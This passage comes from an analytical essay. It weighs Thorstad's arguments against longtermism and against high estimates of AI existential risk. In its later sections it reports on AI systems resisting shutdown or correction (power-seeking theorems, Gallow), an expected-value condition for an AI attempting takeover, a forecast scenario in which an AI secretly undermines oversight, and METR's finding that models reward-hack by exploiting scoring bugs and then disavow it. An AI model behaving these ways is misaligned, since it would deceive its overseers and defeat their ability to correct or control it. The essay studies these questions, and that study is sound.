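The same reasoning about small probabilities applies to the time of perils. Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a longtermist doesn't have to think the hypothesis is likely. A 1% chance may be enough. Suppose we are 99% confident in the simple model and assign a 1% probability to a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. The expected payoff is 0.99 × fv + 0.01 × 1,600fv, or about 17fv, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely scenario. If the later risk is one in a billion per century, the expected payoff is about 1.6 million fv.

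Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument with larger numbers. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, then the expected number is 10^48, and lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-20 saves 10^28 lives in expectation. He thinks Thorstad's models hardly matter when the number is that large.

Chappell accuses Thorstad of working out which model is most likely to be true and then calculating as if it were certain, and the accusation has some basis in the text. In the abstract of the 2022 version, Thorstad says that the hypothesis is "probably false" and concludes that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. In the published version, he calls the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. Neither claim is enough to support that conclusion, because a hypothesis that is probably false can still dominate the expected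 value.

But Thorstad did understand this. When he presented the paper on the forum, he told a reader that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would often be enough to give preventing extinction astronomical value. He thought that, without a good argument, the hypothesis deserved a lower probability, perhaps less than one in a billion. He later explained that he leaves such numbers out of academic papers because referees would say he hadn't justified them. That is understandable, but it means the paper omits the premise it most needs.

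Thorstad gave his full reply in December 2025, in the tenth part of his series on epistemics. He says that when critics call a claim implausible and poorly supported, longtermists give it a small but significant probability, offer no new evidence, and carry on. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and says that anyone can play this "naming game". His example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. This would be terrible if true, but nobody should give it a 1% chance. There are countless detailed stories about the far future, and since they can't all be true, most of them must have tiny probabilities.

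He adds that the time of perils hypothesis combines several claims. Risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then stay low for perhaps a million years without exception. He doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10^-15.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread his post, which was about how to reason when we are unsure which model is right. The 1% was only an illustration. He also said that Thorstad can't treat his own low starting probability as the default and expect everyone else to argue for a higher one. People disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so each side has to give the other some reason to change its mind.

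Chappell was making a point about method, as he says, and the point is correct. But it doesn't show that the stakes are high until somebody supplies a probability, and Thorstad is right to ask for an argument for that probability. The charge of playing the naming game fits Bentham's Bulldog better, because he doesn't show why the chance of 10^52 people should be 0.01% rather than 10^-30.

A chance of a long, safe future isn't enough by itself, either. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. On the simple model, the project is worth fv in either case, so it is worth fv overall. Multiplying the average risk by the average value of surviving wrongly gives about 500fv, because it combines the high risk of one world with the long future of the other. Thorstad makes the same complaint about Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who estimate the risk and the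 length of the future separately. So Chappell's argument requires a single world in which risk is high now and low later.

Even so, a probability of one in a billion for such a world looks far too low. The time of carols is a single bizarre story, whereas a dangerous period could end in many ways. As David Mathers pointed out on the forum, people don't want to die, so they will keep trying to make the world safer, and nobody is working towards endless carols. A pessimist has already accepted Thorstad's first claim, that risk is high now. The main alternative is then that risk stays high or keeps rising, and it is hard to see why that should be a billion times more likely than a fall.

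The argument also largely holds if the risk rises again once or twice. Muñoz Morán added a second dangerous period to the model and found that it reduced the value of the project by less than a fifth. Many such periods would have a larger combined effect.

Thorstad's argument about "shedding zeros" is better. If the objections are independent, giving the 1% reply to four of them reduces Bostrom's hundred million lives to one, and giving it to a dozen reduces the 10^28 lives of Bentham's Bulldog to 10,000. This limits how often anyone can use the reply, but Chappell can still use it once, about the time of perils.

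The case for astronomical value therefore still holds in Thorstad's models, but only for people who assign a reasonable probability to both danger now and lasting safety later. For most of them, both beliefs depend partly on AI. It accounts for ten percentage points of Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk, and it may also be the best reason to think that the danger will end. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence has much less reason to believe either that we are in danger now or that we will be safe later.

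## Whether estimates of AI risk are exaggerated

Thorstad thinks published estimates of AI risk are far too high. He argues this in two academic papers and in his series "Exaggerating the risks", which had reached part 20 by January 2026.

### From climate change to AI

The series starts with climate change because Thorstad can check a longtermist's estimate there against a large body of science. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century at one in a thousand. Thorstad reviewed crop failure, heat stress, sea level rise, tipping points and runaway greenhouse effects, and found no credible scientific basis for a high estimate of near-term risk. He relied on a long report by John Halstead, a researcher close to effective altruism, whose best guess for the indirect risk was about one in 100,000. If Halstead is right, Ord's figure is about a hundred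 times too high.

Ord's largest estimates, one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in ten for AI, are for dangers that nobody can check in this way. Thorstad calls this pattern "regression to the inscrutable". He argues that when evidence suggests a familiar danger is small, longtermists retreat to dangers that are hard to test, and that they now place most of the risk there. If they overestimated the risk from climate change, he argues, they may well have overestimated the others too.

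The researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the EA Forum) noticed the same pattern and explained how it could arise without anyone exaggerating. Suppose ten possible dangers each seem, at first, to have a 10% chance of being catastrophic. Scientists study nine of them thoroughly and find that most are harmless. The tenth is too hard to study, so its estimate stays at 10% and it ends up near the top of the list. Garfinkel thinks we would probably worry less about AI if we could think about it more clearly. But we can't yet, and there is some chance we would worry much more.

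The climate case is also weak evidence about AI. Halstead struggled to get the risk above one in a thousand, so Ord's figure is at the top of what Halstead found defensible. Ord's figure may be a hundred times too high, but that is an error of only a tenth of a percentage point. Estimating AI risk at 10% when it is really 0.1% would be a different sort of mistake, because the error would be almost ten percentage points.

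Thorstad's criticism is stronger when he asks what the AI estimates are based on. Ord himself calls the case for AI risk the most speculative in his book. Garfinkel points out that when evidence is this thin, people's estimates depend heavily on the probability they start from. Some seem to start near 50% and want evidence that AI won't kill everyone, while Garfinkel starts low and wants arguments for raising his estimate. So does Thorstad, who says in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that a high near-term risk from AI is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it.

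### Useful power and pursued power

Thorstad's main target is the report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2021. Carlsmith, who worked there, also presented it to Harvard's effective altruism group as the basic case for worrying about AI. These are the probabilities he gave its six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
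| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems with the right goals are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some flawed systems seek power over people and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

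The third and fourth premises rest on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as power, help with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for most goals, but says this doesn't show that an agent will pursue it, let alone enough power to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

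The bank example shows that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would be useful, but it doesn't show whether AI systems will have similar scruples. Thorstad has his because of his upbringing and human nature, and the question is whether engineers can produce something equivalent. He replies that the case for expecting disaster depends on a very large failure. A system that cares slightly too much about green tea has a flawed goal, but it wouldn't overthrow humanity to get more of it.

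Defenders of the argument point to experiments in which training went wrong. One agent, which earned rewards when it could see no dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

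That is a fair reply to the old worry that a machine would take its instructions absurdly literally. But a model's written answer to an easy moral question doesn't show what the model would do during a long task, when a forbidden shortcut would help and nobody has mentioned ethics.

Carlsmith has since acknowledged that his report paid too little attention to the trade-offs an AI would face. In his later account, whether it seeks power depends on its abilities, on how much it cares about the long-term results, and on its other options. Put simply, an AI that cares only about outcomes will attempt a takeover if

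pS + (1 − p)F > B

where p is the chance of success, S is the value it places on success, F the value it places on failure, and B the value of the best it can get by cooperating. Suppose S is 100, F is 0 and B is 90. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. Any aversion to violence or deception would raise the threshold further.

On this view, a good part of Thorstad's criticism is right, but the original worry returns if an AI becomes so powerful that a takeover would almost certainly succeed. Such an AI would need only a slight preference for taking over to attempt it, unless it objected to the means. Thorstad's human examples are less helpful here, because hardly anyone has ever had an easy opportunity to take over the world.

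### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A state's power is roughly how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the different ways rewards might be assigned to states.

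Turner and colleagues prove that a state offering all the options of another, plus some more, gives the agent at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards. Under similar conditions, the best move is usually the one that keeps more options open. Suppose a very patient agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and gives each a different value. There are 24 ways to assign the four values, and shutdown gets the highest in only six, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in the other eighteen.

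Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he doesn't think they support the conclusion people draw from them. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why humans couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why the AI would try. "Power" in the model also means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales can have a lot of power in this sense without harming anyone.

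He also shows how easily the result can change by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are three places to settle elsewhere, the highest value falls in Dreamland in ten out of thirteen cases. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep forever. If we reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we can no longer predict its behaviour by counting states, which is how the original argument worked.

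Thorstad's last objection is that what holds for most ways of assigning rewards need not hold for most agents that people are likely to build, because engineers don't assign goals at random. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he had an even chance of becoming one.

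This objection succeeds, though it leaves open which goals training will produce. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also complained that the models describe a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. But a con artist can understand morality well and still cheat people. Thorstad recognizes that understanding and motivation are separate questions, and says that anyone who expects an AI to lack the right motives has to argue for it.

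Gallow concluded in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are random, rationality favours some choices, such as those that preserve its present desires and leave less to chance. An AI with bad goals might therefore resist correction. But Gallow's result doesn't show that the AI would disempower humanity. Doing so could even reduce the AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

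### Runaway self-improvement

An AI that could easily defeat humanity would have to be extremely capable. Many people expect such an AI to appear quickly because they think AI will help design better AI, which will design something better still. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, Thorstad argues that this expectation depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't supported.

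One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every couple of years for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research may have the same problem. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and works twice as fast. If the next doubling requires three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. If it requires only one and a half times as much work, it will take three-quarters as long, and progress will accelerate. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the problems get harder, not just on whether AI can improve AI.

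Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If half the time in a research project goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even thinking a thousand times faster will only about double the project's speed. Chips and energy also have physical limits. In areas such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvements in performance.

These are good reasons not to assume that growth will accelerate without limit, but weaker reasons to expect it to slow down soon. Chips kept improving despite the rising difficulty because the industry kept hiring researchers, and a company can copy an AI that does research far more quickly than a university can train a person to do it. Carlsmith's argument also requires only that AI systems, perhaps very many of them, could together overpower us, which wouldn't require them to be thousands of times more intelligent than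 people.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI systems learn to program better than any human, take over AI research and become superintelligent within months. In the scenario, one of them secretly undermines human oversight while shaping its successor. An appendix estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive, using two methods.

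The first extends the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total. The blogger titotal objected that a curve like this gives an early date almost regardless of what AI can do at the start.

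Thorstad discusses the other method, "benchmarks and gaps", in Part 20 of his series. This method estimates when AI will reach the top score on a set of machine-learning research tasks, then adds time for the gaps between those tasks and an engineer's real job, such as working in large codebases without quick feedback. The test scores provide data only for the first step. The forecasters had to estimate most of the gaps by judgement, so the final date looks more precise than it is.

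Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, answered similar criticism from titotal in 2025. They admitted some mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 before the scenario came out. The group published a new model in December 2025. Scott Alexander, another co-author, was more cautious in *My AI Opinions*, putting the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034.

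The critics were right that the models were much less solid than they looked. But this casts more doubt on when advanced AI will arrive than on whether it will be dangerous. Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070, so a delay of a few years hardly affects it.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

When the arguments are this uncertain, another approach is to survey experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This is some evidence that effective altruists and the people they fund are not the only ones who take the danger seriously.

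The number isn't very reliable. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcomes happening because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. This narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the researchers' answers depended partly on the question's wording. They were also experts in building AI, which doesn't make them experts in forecasting.

Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. After months of debate, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it a 0.38% chance. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Thorstad could reasonably see this as a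 sign of social influence, though people already worried about extinction would also be more likely to attend such meetups.

The superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. People who underestimated the speed of progress so badly may also have underestimated the danger, although a mistake about mathematics doesn't show by how much.

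Open Philanthropy had funded the organizations behind both studies, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' low estimate would be hard to explain if that funding had simply bought alarming results.

### Evidence from AI systems

Experience with real AI systems tests some of Thorstad's premises more directly. *AI 2027* extends a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander cites this trend as evidence that AI is improving exponentially at long tasks, fast enough to reach human level near the early end of his range of dates.

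This weakens Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns and makes his low starting probability for very powerful AI harder to defend. Ideas may still be getting harder to find, but more researchers and computing power have so far made up for it. But the trend doesn't prove runaway self-improvement. Companies have greatly increased their spending on AI over the same years, and progress could slow if the increases stopped. Success at software tasks also doesn't automatically lead to an equal gain in the ability to run a laboratory or fight a war.

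There is also evidence against Thorstad's confidence in the good sense of language models. METR (2025) reported, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, that some leading models cheated on its tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. The models disavowed such tricks when METR asked about them, much as GPT-4o refused to spread cancer. So a model that understands what people want doesn't reliably do it, at least when a shortcut would earn a better score.

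But Thorstad asks for evidence that AI systems would disempower humanity, and cheating on a test is far less extreme than that. The same weakness in training could become much more dangerous in a more capable system, or engineers could learn from such incidents and correct it, and the tests don't show which is more likely.

Recent progress leaves much of Carlsmith's estimate open to dispute. If that progress makes his first two premises certain and his other numbers stay the same, the total rises from about 5% to about 10%. But the total is about 0.25% for someone who also gives a 1% chance, instead of 40%, to the step from serious damage to the loss of all human power. Rapid progress and cheating on tests should make that person less confident in the 1% figure, but neither shows whether people could still regain control after a much more serious failure.
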